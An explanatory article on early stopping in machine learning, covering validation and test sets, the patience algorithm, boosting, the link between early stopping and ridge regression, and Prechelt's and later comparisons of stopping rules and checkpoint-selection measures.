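# Early stopping as a guard against overfitting: choosing the validation set, retraining on all the data, and when the best epoch shifts

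## What is early stopping?

Early stopping is a method for keeping a machine-learning model from overfitting, which means fitting accidents of its training data that will not recur in new data. Many models learn through a long series of small adjustments, and past a certain point further adjustments make them worse on new data. The user sets aside part of the data, tests the model on it at intervals during training, and keeps the version that does best. The method needs only a few lines of code and suits almost any model that learns in repeated steps.

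### Training by repetition

A model in this sense is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that bring the function's outputs close to known answers, and the search needs a measure of how far off the outputs are. That measure is the loss. For a model that predicts a quantity, such as a house price, the usual loss on one example is the squared difference between the prediction and the truth. The loss on a whole set of *M* examples is the average:

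L(w) = (1/M) · Σ ℓ(w, xᵢ)

Here *w* stands for the parameters and ℓ(w, xᵢ) for the loss on example *i*. Lower is better.

The standard way to bring the loss down is gradient descent. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares it to finding the lowest point of a landscape in the dark with the help of a ball: let the ball roll a little, stop it, let it roll a little again. The gradient, written ∇L, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the training program moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

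w ← w − ε · ∇L(w)

The learning rate, ε, sets how far the parameters move. Computing the gradient over every example is slow when there are many, so programs usually estimate it from a small random batch. A step is one update of the parameters, computed from one batch. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, with each example used once. With batches of 100, an epoch takes 80 steps for 8,000 training examples and 100 steps for 10,000, so the amount of training in an epoch depends on the size of the training set.

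If it isn't stopped early, gradient descent continues until the gradient is close to zero, at a local minimum of the training loss. A flexible model has often started to overfit by then.

### Overfitting, and why there are three data sets

Fitting a polynomial to points is a simple example of overfitting. Given *K* points, a polynomial of degree *K* − 1 can pass through all of them exactly. Hanada fits a polynomial of degree five to six points scattered around the parabola y = x². The training error is zero, but outside the region of the data the curve swings far from the parabola, because it fits the scatter as well as the underlying pattern. His second example is a classifier of pet photographs. If the training data contains a few white dogs and no white cats, the model can lower its training loss a little by learning that white animals are dogs, and it will then misclassify white cats.

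So the loss on the training data says little about how the model will do on data it has not met. To find that out one needs examples that played no part in fitting the parameters, and careful practice divides the data into three sets:

- The training set fits the parameters. Only these examples enter the gradient.
- The validation set guides choices about the training, such as when to stop or how large a network to use. The program computes the loss on it and leaves the parameters alone.
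- The test set measures the final result. It comes out once, at the end, when no choices remain.

The third set is needed because choosing a model by its validation loss is a weak form of fitting, even though the model never trained on the validation examples. Suppose a practitioner compares ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. Each loss depends partly on luck, because the validation set is a finite sample, and the chosen version was probably luckier than most. Its validation loss therefore tends to be lower than its loss on fresh data. Hanada calls it a common mistake to choose between network designs by their performance on the test set, because the choice then fits the test set, which no longer shows how the chosen design handles new data.

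### The idealised curves

Textbooks usually explain early stopping with a drawing of two curves, the training loss and the validation loss, plotted against epochs. The training loss falls steeply at first, then more slowly, and never rises. The validation loss falls with it at first, flattens, reaches a minimum and then climbs. Training should stop at that minimum, because until then the model is still learning patterns that generalize, and afterwards any further improvement on the training set makes it worse on other data.

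An early experiment shows how large the effect can be. In *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets* (1989), Morgan and Bourlard built a deliberately hard artificial problem. They drew 64 random points in four dimensions, assigned them arbitrarily to 16 classes, and made two data sets by adding different random noise to the same points. They trained neural networks of several sizes on one set for 10,000 passes and tested them on the other every 100 passes. When the range of the noise was half that of the points, their largest network, with 128 hidden units, classified 47.2% of the training examples correctly after 5,000 passes and 91.1% after 10,000. Between those two points, its accuracy on the other set fell from 40.5% to 28.1%.

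The extra training generally hurt larger networks more. Between pass 5,000 and pass 10,000, the network with 8 hidden units lost 1.2 percentage points on the second set, the one with 16 lost 4.2, and losses kept rising with size, reaching 12.4 points for the largest, which had 128. The exception was the smallest network, with 4 units, which lost 5.3 points. At pass 5,000 the 128-unit network had been nearly the best, so most of the apparent harm from size came from training a large network too long.

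### The patience algorithm

Prechelt's *Early Stopping* gives the basic rule: split off a validation set, train on the rest while checking the validation error every few epochs, stop as soon as the error is higher than at the previous check, and go back to the parameters from that previous check. Prechelt then explains that this rule is too hasty, because real validation curves are jagged, unlike the smooth one in the drawing. One of his plots, for a small network classifying samples of glass, has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. The basic rule would stop just after the first dip it detected.

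The common remedy is to stop only after a fixed number of epochs without improvement. This number is called the patience, written *p* here. The program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at one moment in training, so waiting too long does not harm the result. The procedure below also limits the total number of epochs as a backstop.

1. Set the best validation loss so far to infinity and the count of failures to zero.
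2. Train for one epoch on the training set.
3. Compute the loss on the validation set, without updating the parameters.
4. If this loss is lower than the best so far, record it as the new best, save a checkpoint, note the epoch number, and set the count of failures back to zero.
5. If it is not lower, add one to the count of failures.
6. If the count has reached *p*, or the epoch limit has come, end the training. Otherwise return to line 2.
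7. Return the saved checkpoint and its epoch number.

Line 4 compares the current loss with the best loss so far, not with the loss one epoch earlier. Each new checkpoint can overwrite the last, so the procedure needs to store only one extra copy of the parameters.

The table below follows an invented run with a patience of 3.

| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Best so far | Failures | What the program does |
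|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 | saves a checkpoint |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 | saves a checkpoint |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0 | saves a checkpoint |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 1 | goes on |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 2 | goes on |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | saves a checkpoint |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | saves a checkpoint |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 1 | goes on |
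| 9 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 2 | goes on |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 3 | ends; returns the checkpoint from epoch 7 |

Training ends at epoch 10, but the model returned is from epoch 7, the best epoch. The last three epochs served only to confirm that the model had stopped improving. Every improvement resets the count, so a run that ends because it reached the patience limit always ends exactly *p* epochs after the best one. Khapra's lecture slides, *Early stopping*, state the rule as stopping at point *k* and returning the model from point *k* − *p*.

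Epoch 5 improved on epoch 4 but did not beat the validation loss of 0.63 from epoch 3, so it counted as a second failure. With a patience of 1 or 2, the program would have stopped at epoch 4 or 5 respectively and returned the model from epoch 3, missing the lower losses that followed. More patience would have taken more computing time, and the table doesn't show whether it would have led to a loss below 0.55. Other stopping rules depend on how far the validation loss has risen, or on whether the training loss is still falling, and a later section compares them with patience.

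The "best epoch" is the one that scored lowest on this validation set, which was epoch 7. The epoch that would score lowest on unlimited fresh data might be 6 or 9, or even one the run never reached.

Course notes from Duke University describe the behaviour in the table, where training returns the parameters with the lowest validation loss. Software does not always do this. *EarlyStopping*, the patience routine in the popular neural network library Keras, does so only if the user turns on an option that is off by default. Otherwise, it leaves the model with its parameters from the final epoch. In the run above, that would be the model from epoch 10, with a validation loss of 0.60 instead of 0.55.

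### Boosting: counting trees instead of epochs

Not every model that learns by repetition is a neural network. Gradient boosting, a favourite method for data in tables, builds its model from many small decision trees, each of which is a short chain of yes-or-no questions ending in a number. The program starts with a crude guess, such as the average answer. It then fits a small tree to the errors that remain, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction, and repeats:

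F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + ν · h_m(x)

In this formula, h_m is the tree added in round *m*, F_m is the model after that round, and ν is a learning rate, often 0.1 or less. The first trees capture the broad pattern. Later trees fit the remaining errors, which eventually are mostly noise, so the validation loss follows the same sort of curve as before, with the number of trees in place of the number of epochs.

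The patience algorithm works almost unchanged for boosted trees. With a patience of 50, if the validation loss is lowest at 340 trees, the program builds 390 and keeps the first 340. It doesn't need checkpoints, because adding a tree leaves the earlier ones unchanged. A round of boosting adds one tree regardless of the number of training examples, whereas an epoch of neural-network training contains more steps when the training set is larger.

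### Where the method came from

Müller (2012), in *Regularization Techniques to Improve Generalization*, credits the original description of early stopping to a 1986 technical report by Plaut, Nowlan and Hinton on learning by back-propagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network. Morgan and Bourlard used the method while training networks to identify the sounds in recorded German speech. They checked performance on separate data after each pass and stopped when it no longer improved. With that safeguard, a network with ten times as many hidden units as the best one scored only 3.1 percentage points lower. They called the set that guided the stopping the "test" set and the untouched one the "validation" set, the reverse of today's usage. Earlier users had mostly chosen a stopping rule by habit or by eye. In the 1990s, Prechelt compared 14 rules over 1,296 training runs.

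### The price of holding data out

Early stopping depends on a validation set of examples that the model never learns from. If someone with 10,000 labelled examples puts 2,000 into the validation set, only four fifths of the data is left for training. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017) explain in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* that a small validation set gives a noisy estimate of the loss, which can lead to stopping at the wrong time, while a large one leaves out information that could have been used in training. Losing those training examples can matter when examples are scarce or expensive to label, though the paper adds that it may hardly matter with very large data sets.

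Once the first run, the selection run, has found the best epoch, the validation set is no longer needed for stopping, so the practitioner can merge it with the training set and train a new model from scratch on the combined data. Prechelt kept his validation examples out of training throughout to measure the stopping rules alone, but remarked that in a real application one would retrain on all the data.

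The retraining run, however, has no validation set. The program can still compute the loss on the 2,000 returned examples, but the model is now training on them, so that loss will tend to keep falling with the rest of the training loss even if the model overfits. The stopping point has to come from the selection run, on the assumption that it still holds for a larger training set. In the example, the best epoch was the seventh. With batches of 100, seven epochs take 560 steps on 8,000 examples and 700 steps on 10,000. Training for "as long as before" could therefore mean seven epochs or 560 steps, and there is no held-out loss to check which, if either, is right.

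## Why does stopping early limit overfitting?

Whether a stopping point carries over to a larger training set depends on how stopping early affects the model. We can work this out exactly for linear regression trained by gradient descent. The model predicts a weighted sum of its inputs, and all the weights start at zero. Each step uses the whole training set, so one step is one epoch. The loss is half the mean squared error, with the half included only to cancel a factor of 2 in the gradient.

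### One direction at a time

Suppose the model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, with both inputs centred on their averages and put on the same scale. The two inputs tend to rise and fall together, so changing the weight on one alters the best weight for the other. This dependence disappears if we instead describe each house by its overall size (area plus rooms) and its roominess (rooms minus area). These two combinations are uncorrelated, so gradient descent learns their weights independently.

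Any linear regression splits into such independent directions, however many inputs it has. They are the eigenvectors of the matrix XᵀX/n, where X holds the inputs of the *n* training examples. Each direction has an eigenvalue λ, the average squared value of the inputs along it. This λ is also the curvature of the training loss, meaning how steeply the loss rises as the weight moves away from its best-fitting value. If ŵ is that best-fitting value, the loss along one direction is (λ/2)(w − ŵ)² plus a constant, its gradient is λ(w − ŵ), and a step with learning rate ε is

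w ← w + ελ(ŵ − w)

Each step closes the same fraction, ελ, of the remaining gap. After *k* steps a share (1 − ελ)ᵏ of the gap is left, which for a small learning rate is very nearly exp(−λt), where t = εk is the learning rate times the number of steps. The weight has then reached

w(t) = (1 − exp(−λt)) · ŵ

Suppose λ is 1 for size and 0.01 for roominess. After 300 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, t is 3. The weight on size has covered 95% of the distance to its best-fitting value, and the weight on roominess has covered 3%. The weight on roominess would take 30,000 steps to reach 95%.

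The data are also least reliable in the slow directions. The best-fitting weight ŵ differs from the true weight w* because the labels contain random error. If that error has variance σ², the variance of ŵ around w* is σ²/(nλ). Few houses have many more rooms than is usual for their floor area, so the data provide little information about how roominess affects price, and the variance of its fitted weight is a hundred times that of the weight on size. Stopping early keeps the roominess weight close to zero, and by then the weight on size is already nearly right.

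In this account, a strong pattern is a direction along which the inputs vary a lot. Gradient descent learns such directions faster, even when others matter more for the price. If buyers paid mainly for roominess, training would still learn it slowly, and stopping early would lose real signal.

### The resemblance to a ridge penalty

Ridge regression, also known as L2 regularization, is an older way of holding weights down. It adds a penalty (α/2)w² to the loss for each weight and trains to the end. Along one direction the minimum lies where λ(w − ŵ) + αw = 0, so

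w = λ/(λ + α) · ŵ

This too is a fraction of the best-fitting weight, and the fraction is small where the curvature is small. For low curvatures the two fractions are close to λt and λ/α, and they agree if α = 1/t, that is

α = 1/(learning rate × number of steps)

More steps therefore act like a weaker penalty. The match is only rough at higher curvatures, as the table shows.

| λt | Fraction fitted by stopping at *t* | Fraction fitted by ridge with α = 1/t |
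|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 33% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 2 | 86% | 67% |
| 5 | 99% | 83% |

Early stopping always fits more than the matching ridge penalty does, and no other way of converting *t* into α makes the two agree in every direction at once. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) shows that the fraction fitted by stopping is at most 1.2985 times the ridge fraction. The error due to noise grows with the square of the fraction, so it is at most 1.2985², or about 1.69, times that of ridge. The error due to unlearned signal is never larger than under ridge. The expected squared error of the weights is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge, whatever the inputs and whenever training stops.

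An exact match requires a different penalty for each direction, λ/(exp(λt) − 1). At t = 3, this penalty is 0.33 for roominess, almost exactly 1/t, but only 0.05 for size. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024) prove a similar equivalence for ordinary gradient descent with nearly any schedule of learning rates in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*. When the learning rate varies, replacing *t* with the sum of the learning rates used so far gives a good approximation. A schedule that shrinks the learning rate fast enough keeps that sum below a fixed limit and may stop learning before the model overfits.

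### The best moment to stop

The fitted fraction leads directly to the error curve. Write *a* for exp(−λt), the share of the gap still open at time *t*. The weight is then (1 − a)ŵ, and ŵ is the true weight w* plus a random error with mean zero and variance σ²/(nλ). The expected squared distance from w* has two parts:

a²·w*² + (1 − a)²·σ²/(nλ)

The first part is signal not yet learned, and it shrinks as training goes on. The second is noise already learned, and it grows. Dividing by w*² expresses the error relative to the signal:

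error = a² + (1 − a)²/x, with x = n · λ · (w*²/σ²)

The ratio w*²/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio of the direction, so *x* is the sample size times the curvature times this ratio. It measures how much can be learned about this weight from the data. At *x* = 1, the random error in the best-fitting weight is typically as large as the true weight.

Before training, *a* is 1 and the error is 1. After endless training, *a* is 0 and the error is 1/x. The minimum lies between them. Setting the derivative with respect to *a* to zero gives a = (1 − a)/x, so a = 1/(1 + x). Since *a* is exp(−λt), the best time is

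t* = log(1 + x)/λ

where log is the natural logarithm, and putting a = 1/(1 + x) back into the error gives a minimum of 1/(1 + x). A stronger signal or less noise calls for longer training, though only logarithmically. The sample size enters through *x*, so t* moves when the data set grows, which a later section takes up.

Suppose there are 100 houses and the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.1 for both weights.

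| | Size (λ = 1) | Roominess (λ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 10 | 0.1 |
| Best time t* | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| Steps at a learning rate of 0.01 | about 240 | about 950 |
| Fraction fitted at t* | 91% | 9% |
| Error at t* | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| Error after endless training | 0.100 | 10 |

Stopping early hardly matters for size but matters a great deal for roominess, even though there is little to learn about roominess. Past t = 20, or about 2,000 steps, the model would do better with a weight of zero on roominess, and its error there eventually reaches ten times the signal.

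### One stopping time for all directions

In the table, the best time to stop is 2.4 for size and 9.5 for roominess, a factor of four apart, but a training run can stop at only one time. Stopping at 2.4 gives roominess an error of 0.959 instead of 0.909, while stopping at 9.5 gives size an error of 0.100 instead of 0.091.

A ridge penalty avoids this conflict when the signal-to-noise ratio is the same in every direction. If α = 1/(n × signal-to-noise ratio), which is 0.1 here, the ridge fraction λ/(λ + α) equals x/(1 + x), the best fraction for every λ. This single penalty fits 91% of size and 9% of roominess, the same fractions each would reach if it stopped at its own best time.

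Using a common stopping time adds little error in this example. The two errors sum to 1.009 at the best common time, about 9.5, compared with 1.000 for ridge and 10.1 for endless training.

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, compared early stopping with ridge regression in large linear models. They drew inputs at random with equal variance in every direction, generated labels from random true weights plus noise, and set the signal-to-noise ratio at 5. With optimal stopping, the error came within 3% of optimal ridge's, which no method can beat under these assumptions. This error includes label noise, which no model can remove, so the percentage gap in avoidable error is somewhat larger.

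The gap was widest when there were as many examples as parameters. In a finite sample, the curvatures differ by chance even if the inputs truly vary equally in all directions, and when the two numbers are equal, the curvatures spread down to zero. Directions with tiny but nonzero curvature do the most damage in a long training run. With twice as many examples as parameters, the smallest curvature is well above zero. With half as many, half of the directions have zero curvature, so gradient descent never moves along them, and the other half have curvatures well above zero. This is why Advani and Saxe could reduce the harm from overtraining by making a model either smaller or larger.

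Weights keep their starting values along any direction in which training doesn't move them. Stopping early keeps the weights close to their starting values overall, which helps only if those values are near zero. In the published version of their paper, Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) show that early stopping is no longer near-optimal when the starting weights are large.

Theorists disagree on whether early stopping can fully replace a penalty, largely because they assume different signals. Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, assume that the signal is spread evenly over the directions. Under that assumption, stopped gradient descent never quite matches the best ridge penalty, except in trivial cases such as when all the nonzero curvatures are equal. If the loss already includes the best penalty, the error falls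 until the end of training, so stopping early doesn't help. Ali and colleagues, also assuming an even spread, show that the error of stopping is at most 1.22 times that of ridge when both methods are tuned. In their simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 inputs, the ratio was 1.0036.

*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of an even spread, and ridge loses its advantage. The theorem covers any problem in which the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise, under some technical conditions on the inputs. The avoidable error of stopped gradient descent is always at most a constant multiple of ridge's. On some problems ridge does far worse, even with the best penalty, and its disadvantage grows as a power of the sample size. This may be because, when the signal sits in directions of high curvature, ridge leaves a share α/(λ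 + α) of it unlearned, while gradient descent leaves exp(−λt), which shrinks much faster as the curvature λ grows. The theorem is consistent with Stark and Steinberger's result, because the constant factor still allows gradient descent to do slightly worse than ridge.

### When examples far outnumber parameters

In any one direction, stopping at the best time lowers the error from 1/x to 1/(1 + x). This cuts the error by a factor of 11 when x = 0.1, but by only about 0.1% when x = 1,000. Since x grows with the sample size, early stopping should make almost no difference once data are plentiful.

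Amari, Murata and colleagues, in *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, reached this conclusion for a broad class of models, including nonlinear networks. They make four assumptions:

- Some setting of the parameters reproduces the process that generated the data.
- The loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the model gives high probability to the observed labels.
- Every combination of parameters has a measurable effect on the predictions, which rules out directions of zero curvature.
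- The number of examples, *n*, is very large compared with the number of parameters, *m*.

Under these conditions, a fully trained model's expected loss on new data is m/(2n) above the minimum, so each parameter adds 1/(2n). Stopping each run at its ideal moment, chosen with perfect knowledge, lowers the expected loss by 1/(4n), as much as removing half a parameter would. (The paper's text gives this reduction as 1/(2n), but its proof gives 1/(4n).) With 100 parameters, the excess loss falls by half a percent.

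The proof is geometric. Late in training, the parameters move along a nearly straight line towards their best-fitting values, which lie a short distance from the true values. Half the time, they approach from the side facing away from the true values, so no earlier point on the line is closer to the true values than the endpoint. The other half of the time, the line does pass closer before it ends. But in a space of many dimensions, a random line is almost at right angles to the gap between the fitted and true values, so its closest point is only slightly closer than the endpoint.

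In practice nobody knows the best moment to stop, and finding it requires held-out examples. Amari and colleagues calculate how many to hold out (see the section on choosing the validation set) and find that even with the best split, early stopping does slightly worse than training to the end on all the data. They tested the theory on a small classifier with 108 parameters, using labels generated by another network. With more than about 30 examples per parameter, or about 3,200 in total, training to the end on all the data gave better results. With fewer, early stopping greatly improved the results. They add that practical data sets are often too small to reach the range where early stopping is useless.

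### What carries over to deep networks

The last layer of a neural network usually computes a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers. If those layers stay fixed, training the last one on squared error is linear regression, and the whole analysis applies with the features as inputs. Advani and colleagues simulated this case with 300 noisy examples generated by a network of 30 hidden units. With optimal stopping, larger networks always did better, up to the largest tried, with 16,326 hidden units. With very long training, networks with about 60 hidden units did best.

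Advani and Saxe then trained both layers and saw much the same pattern. It also appeared, less sharply, when they trained networks to tell handwritten sevens from nines. Contrary to the linear model, the fully trained network's error did not grow without limit under endless training when parameters and examples were equal in number. It still peaked there, but it levelled off. They caution that the linear analysis holds only approximately for such networks.

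Depth alone does not change the order in which a network learns different directions. Advani and colleagues show that in deep networks without nonlinearities, started from small weights, the extra layers speed up or slow down learning in all directions together, and the network still learns low-curvature directions last. However, the small starting weights make the early part of training very slow.

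The effect of model size on the stopping time is harder to carry over from linear models to deep networks. Shen, Gao and Ma (2022), in *On Optimal Early Stopping*, calculated that in the standard linear model a larger model should train for longer. In their experiments with deep networks on common image data sets, larger networks reached their best point sooner. They attribute the conflict to the linear model's assumption that a larger model captures more of the information behind the labels. A big network already extracts more features than the labels depend on, and further ones mostly add noise. When they built this surplus into a linear model, the best stopping time fell with model size, as in the experiments. The formula for t* still holds in the revised model, but λ and the signal-to-noise ratio depend on model size differently.

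The linear account also assumes that the directions and their curvatures are fixed. A deep network changes its features as it learns, so both can shift during training, and a t* computed at the start may be wrong by the end. Sonthalia and colleagues note that linear theory describes a network well only in "lazy" training, where the network stays close to a linear approximation of itself. They also cite research on grokking, in which a network first overfits and then, after much more training, begins to generalize. This research attributes grokking to a shift from lazy training to learning new features. The patience algorithm could easily stop such a network before it began to generalize.

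## Which rule and which measure should decide when to stop?

In linear regression there is a formula for the best time to stop, but it depends on the true weights and the noise, which nobody knows in practice. A practitioner has only the validation curve, and has to decide what to measure on the validation set, how long a rise to tolerate and which checkpoint to keep. These decisions can change the best epoch several-fold, and therefore the number of epochs that would be used for retraining.

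### Why validation curves are jagged

The validation error in Prechelt's glass run had 16 local minima. Four of them were lower than any earlier point, and the lowest came at epoch 205. Training to epoch 400 instead of stopping shortly after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, took about seven times as long and lowered the validation error by 1.1%.

He found that the minima in such curves usually differ little in height but may lie far apart in time. Which minimum the rule finds therefore has little effect on the error but a large effect on the epoch number. Someone using the best epoch from this run to retrain could have chosen 45 or 205, depending on the stopping rule.

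Prechelt gives several reasons for the jaggedness. Training moves the parameters in finite steps, and a single step can overshoot and make the model abruptly worse. The validation set is a finite sample, so the loss measured on it is only an estimate. The same change to the parameters can also matter a great deal in one part of the parameter space and hardly at all in another.

### Three families of stopping rules

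Write V(t) for the validation loss after epoch *t*, and V_best(t) for the lowest validation loss up to then. Prechelt's first family of rules uses the generalization loss, which is the percentage by which the current loss exceeds the best so far:

GL(t) = 100 · (V(t)/V_best(t) − 1)

The rule GL_α stops training as soon as GL(t) exceeds a threshold α. GL₂, for example, tolerates a rise of 2%.

The second family also looks at the training loss. The idea is that a model that is still learning fast has a good chance of making up for a temporary rise in validation loss. Training progress over the last *k* epochs is

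P(t) = 1000 · (average training loss / lowest training loss − 1)

with both losses taken over those *k* epochs. It is large while the training loss is falling steeply and approaches zero as the loss levels off. The rule PQ_α stops when GL(t)/P(t) exceeds α.

The third family ignores how much the validation loss changes. The rule UP_s divides training into strips of *k* epochs and stops when the loss has risen over *s* strips in a row. UP resembles patience, but it compares each strip with the one before rather than each epoch with the best so far. It therefore suits methods that remove parts of a network during training, which can keep the loss far above its earlier minimum for a long time.

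The invented run from the first section shows how much the stopping point can depend on the rule. If the program checks the validation loss after every epoch, GL₂ stops at epoch 4, where the loss of 0.65 is 3.2% above the best so far, and returns the model from epoch 3. GL₅ continues to epoch 10, where the loss is 9.1% above the best, and returns the model from epoch 7. With strips of five epochs, training progress at epoch 10 is 352, so the quotient is only 0.026, and even PQ₀.₅ would continue. UP would also continue, because the loss is lower at epoch 10 (0.60) than at epoch 5 (0.64).

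None of these rules is certain to end training. For instance, GL never stops the run if the validation loss levels off without rising. Prechelt therefore also stopped a run when progress fell below 0.1 or after 3,000 epochs.

### What slower rules gain

Prechelt tested 14 rules from the three families on 12 real problems with between 214 and 7,200 examples. He split each problem's data in three different ways, each time using half the examples for training and a quarter each for validation and testing. He trained 12 small network designs three times on each split, for a total of 1,296 runs. He applied all 14 rules to every run, so differences between the rules cannot come from luck in the starting weights. Each rule returned the checkpoint with the lowest validation error up to its stopping point.

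The table gives averages for six of the 14 rules. The last column is the share of runs in which the rule reached the lowest validation error of all 14.

| Rule | Training time (GL₂ = 1) | Test error (GL₂ = 1) | Found the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP₂ | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL₂ | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP₄ | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| GL₅ | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| PQ₃ | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |
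| UP₈ | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

Going from the fastest rule to the slowest ones lowered the test error by about 4% and took about four times as long. Most of that gain came from moving from UP₂ to GL₂, which lowered the error by 2.3% and took 30% more time. Moving on from GL₂ to PQ₃ lowered it by another 1.2% but tripled the time. PQ₃ trained for about three times as long as it took to reach the checkpoint it returned, so much of the extra time went to confirming that the best checkpoint had already passed.

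No family of stopping rules was clearly better than the others. Prechelt recommends a fast rule unless a gain of a few percent is worth several times the computing. He suggests GL for someone who trains many networks and keeps the best, because it finds the lowest error relatively often for its speed. He suggests UP for a single run, or PQ if the network hardly overfits.

Prechelt's networks had at most 32 hidden units, and all used one training algorithm that updates the weights once per epoch. He expected similar behaviour only on problems of roughly similar size and difficulty. The comparison also left out any rule that always trains to the limit, so an even slower rule might have led to lower errors.

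### Ending the run and keeping a checkpoint

A stopping rule determines when to end training and which saved checkpoint to keep. Programs usually base both decisions on the same measure, but a measure can be good for one and bad for the other. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the two decisions experimentally in *Don't stop me now*.

They trained classifiers with three losses. Cross-entropy, the usual one, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the true class. PolyLoss, in the version they used, adds 1 − *p* to cross-entropy. C-Loss is 1 − exp(−u²/2σ²), where *u* is the difference between the label and the model's score and σ is 0.5. C-Loss levels off for large errors, which limits how much one badly wrong example can add to the total loss.

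They scored the results by three metrics:

- Accuracy is the share of examples the model classifies correctly.
- Macro-F1 measures, for each class, how well the model finds its members without false alarms, and then averages over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely the predicted classes agree with the true ones, taking every kind of mistake into account.

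Apicella and colleagues used 26 tabular data sets with at least 1,000 examples each and two image collections, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). For the tabular data, they trained networks with one hidden layer for 20,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, varying the network size from 0.3 to 50 parameters per training example. For the images, they trained ResNet-50, a standard deep network, from scratch.

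Every run went to its full length. They then chose a checkpoint in two ways: from the whole run, or only from the epochs before a patience of 20 would have ended it. Either way they kept the checkpoint that did best on the validation set by a given measure, which was one of the three losses or the metric itself. They compared its test score, m_kept, with the best test score at any epoch of the full run, m_best:

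gap = (m_best − m_kept)/m_best

A gap of 0.2 means the chosen checkpoint scored 20% below the best one. The table shows the 95th percentile of the gaps for models trained with cross-entropy, so one run in twenty had a larger gap.

| Data and metric | Measure on the validation set | Choice from the full run | Patience of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, macro-F1 | Cross-entropy | 0.312 | 0.335 |
| | C-Loss | 0.218 | 0.387 |
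| | Macro-F1 | 0.171 | 0.434 |
| Tables, accuracy | Cross-entropy | 0.125 | 0.171 |
| | C-Loss | 0.193 | 0.163 |
| | Accuracy | 0.104 | 0.198 |
| Images, macro-F1 | Cross-entropy | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| | C-Loss | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| | Macro-F1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

On the tabular data, choosing the epoch by the metric itself gave the smallest gap when the whole run was available and the largest with patience-based stopping. For macro-F1, the gap rose from 0.171 to 0.434. Choosing by cross-entropy gave a much larger gap after a full run, at 0.312, but patience hardly changed it.

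Under patience, the best measure on tabular data was always the loss function used to train the model for macro-F1 and the Matthews coefficient, and always C-Loss for accuracy. With C-Loss and accuracy, patience even reduced the gap from 0.193 to 0.163. Stopping early can reduce the gap when the measure would otherwise pick a late checkpoint that does badly on the test set.

### Why a good measure can end training too soon

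A metric such as accuracy changes only when the model's answer to some example changes. The smallest tabular data set used by Apicella and colleagues has 1,000 examples. After they set aside a tenth for testing and 15% of the rest for validation, they had 135 validation examples, so accuracy could move only in steps of 0.74 percentage points. The model may be getting closer to the right answer on several examples without yet changing its answer to any of them. The loss then falls while accuracy stays flat, and Apicella and colleagues' patience rule counts an epoch that only ties the best accuracy as a failure to improve.

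Twenty epochs was also a very short time in these runs. With 765 training examples and batches of 64, it was 240 steps, a thousandth of the full run. Macro-F1 is probably the most vulnerable metric here, because a model scores zero on a rare class until it correctly identifies at least one member, even if it is close to doing so. Macro-F1 can therefore stay flat from the start.

The worst failures came from image models trained with C-Loss. With macro-F1 used both to stop training and to choose which model to keep, the gap was 0.037 after a full run and 0.972 under patience, so at least one run in twenty ended with an almost useless model. C-Loss is nearly flat for examples that the model gets badly wrong, which may have slowed early learning so much that patience ran out.

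For image models trained with cross-entropy, patience made almost no difference. So whether the reversal occurs depends on how fast the validation measure improves relative to the patience.

Apicella and colleagues tried only one patience and one deep architecture, kept the optimizer settings fixed, and did not vary the size of the validation set separately. The gaps somewhat overstate the real drop in performance, because the reference score is the best of up to 20,000 test scores and so is partly luck. Even a perfect choice of checkpoint would usually show a gap. This affects all the measures, so it matters less for comparing them. The 95th percentile describes bad cases, and typical gaps were smaller.

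### How much patience is enough?

Longer patience is the obvious remedy, and 2024 tests on boosted trees had already pointed to it. In three popular boosting programs, models that stopped on classification error did much worse when the patience was below about 100 trees, while a patience of 300 came close to never stopping early. Stopping on cross-entropy was much less sensitive to short patience, but with long patience it gave about 2% more classification errors. Stopping on the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, worked very well with long patience and was only slightly more sensitive to short patience than stopping on cross-entropy. For regression, even a patience of 10 or 20 trees did little harm.

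Patience should be longer for a measure that moves in jumps than for a smooth one. Training can also use two measures, for example by stopping when the validation loss no longer improves and keeping the checkpoint with the best accuracy. Apicella and colleagues suggest this for future work but did not test it. This approach can still fail if the loss starts rising long before accuracy peaks.

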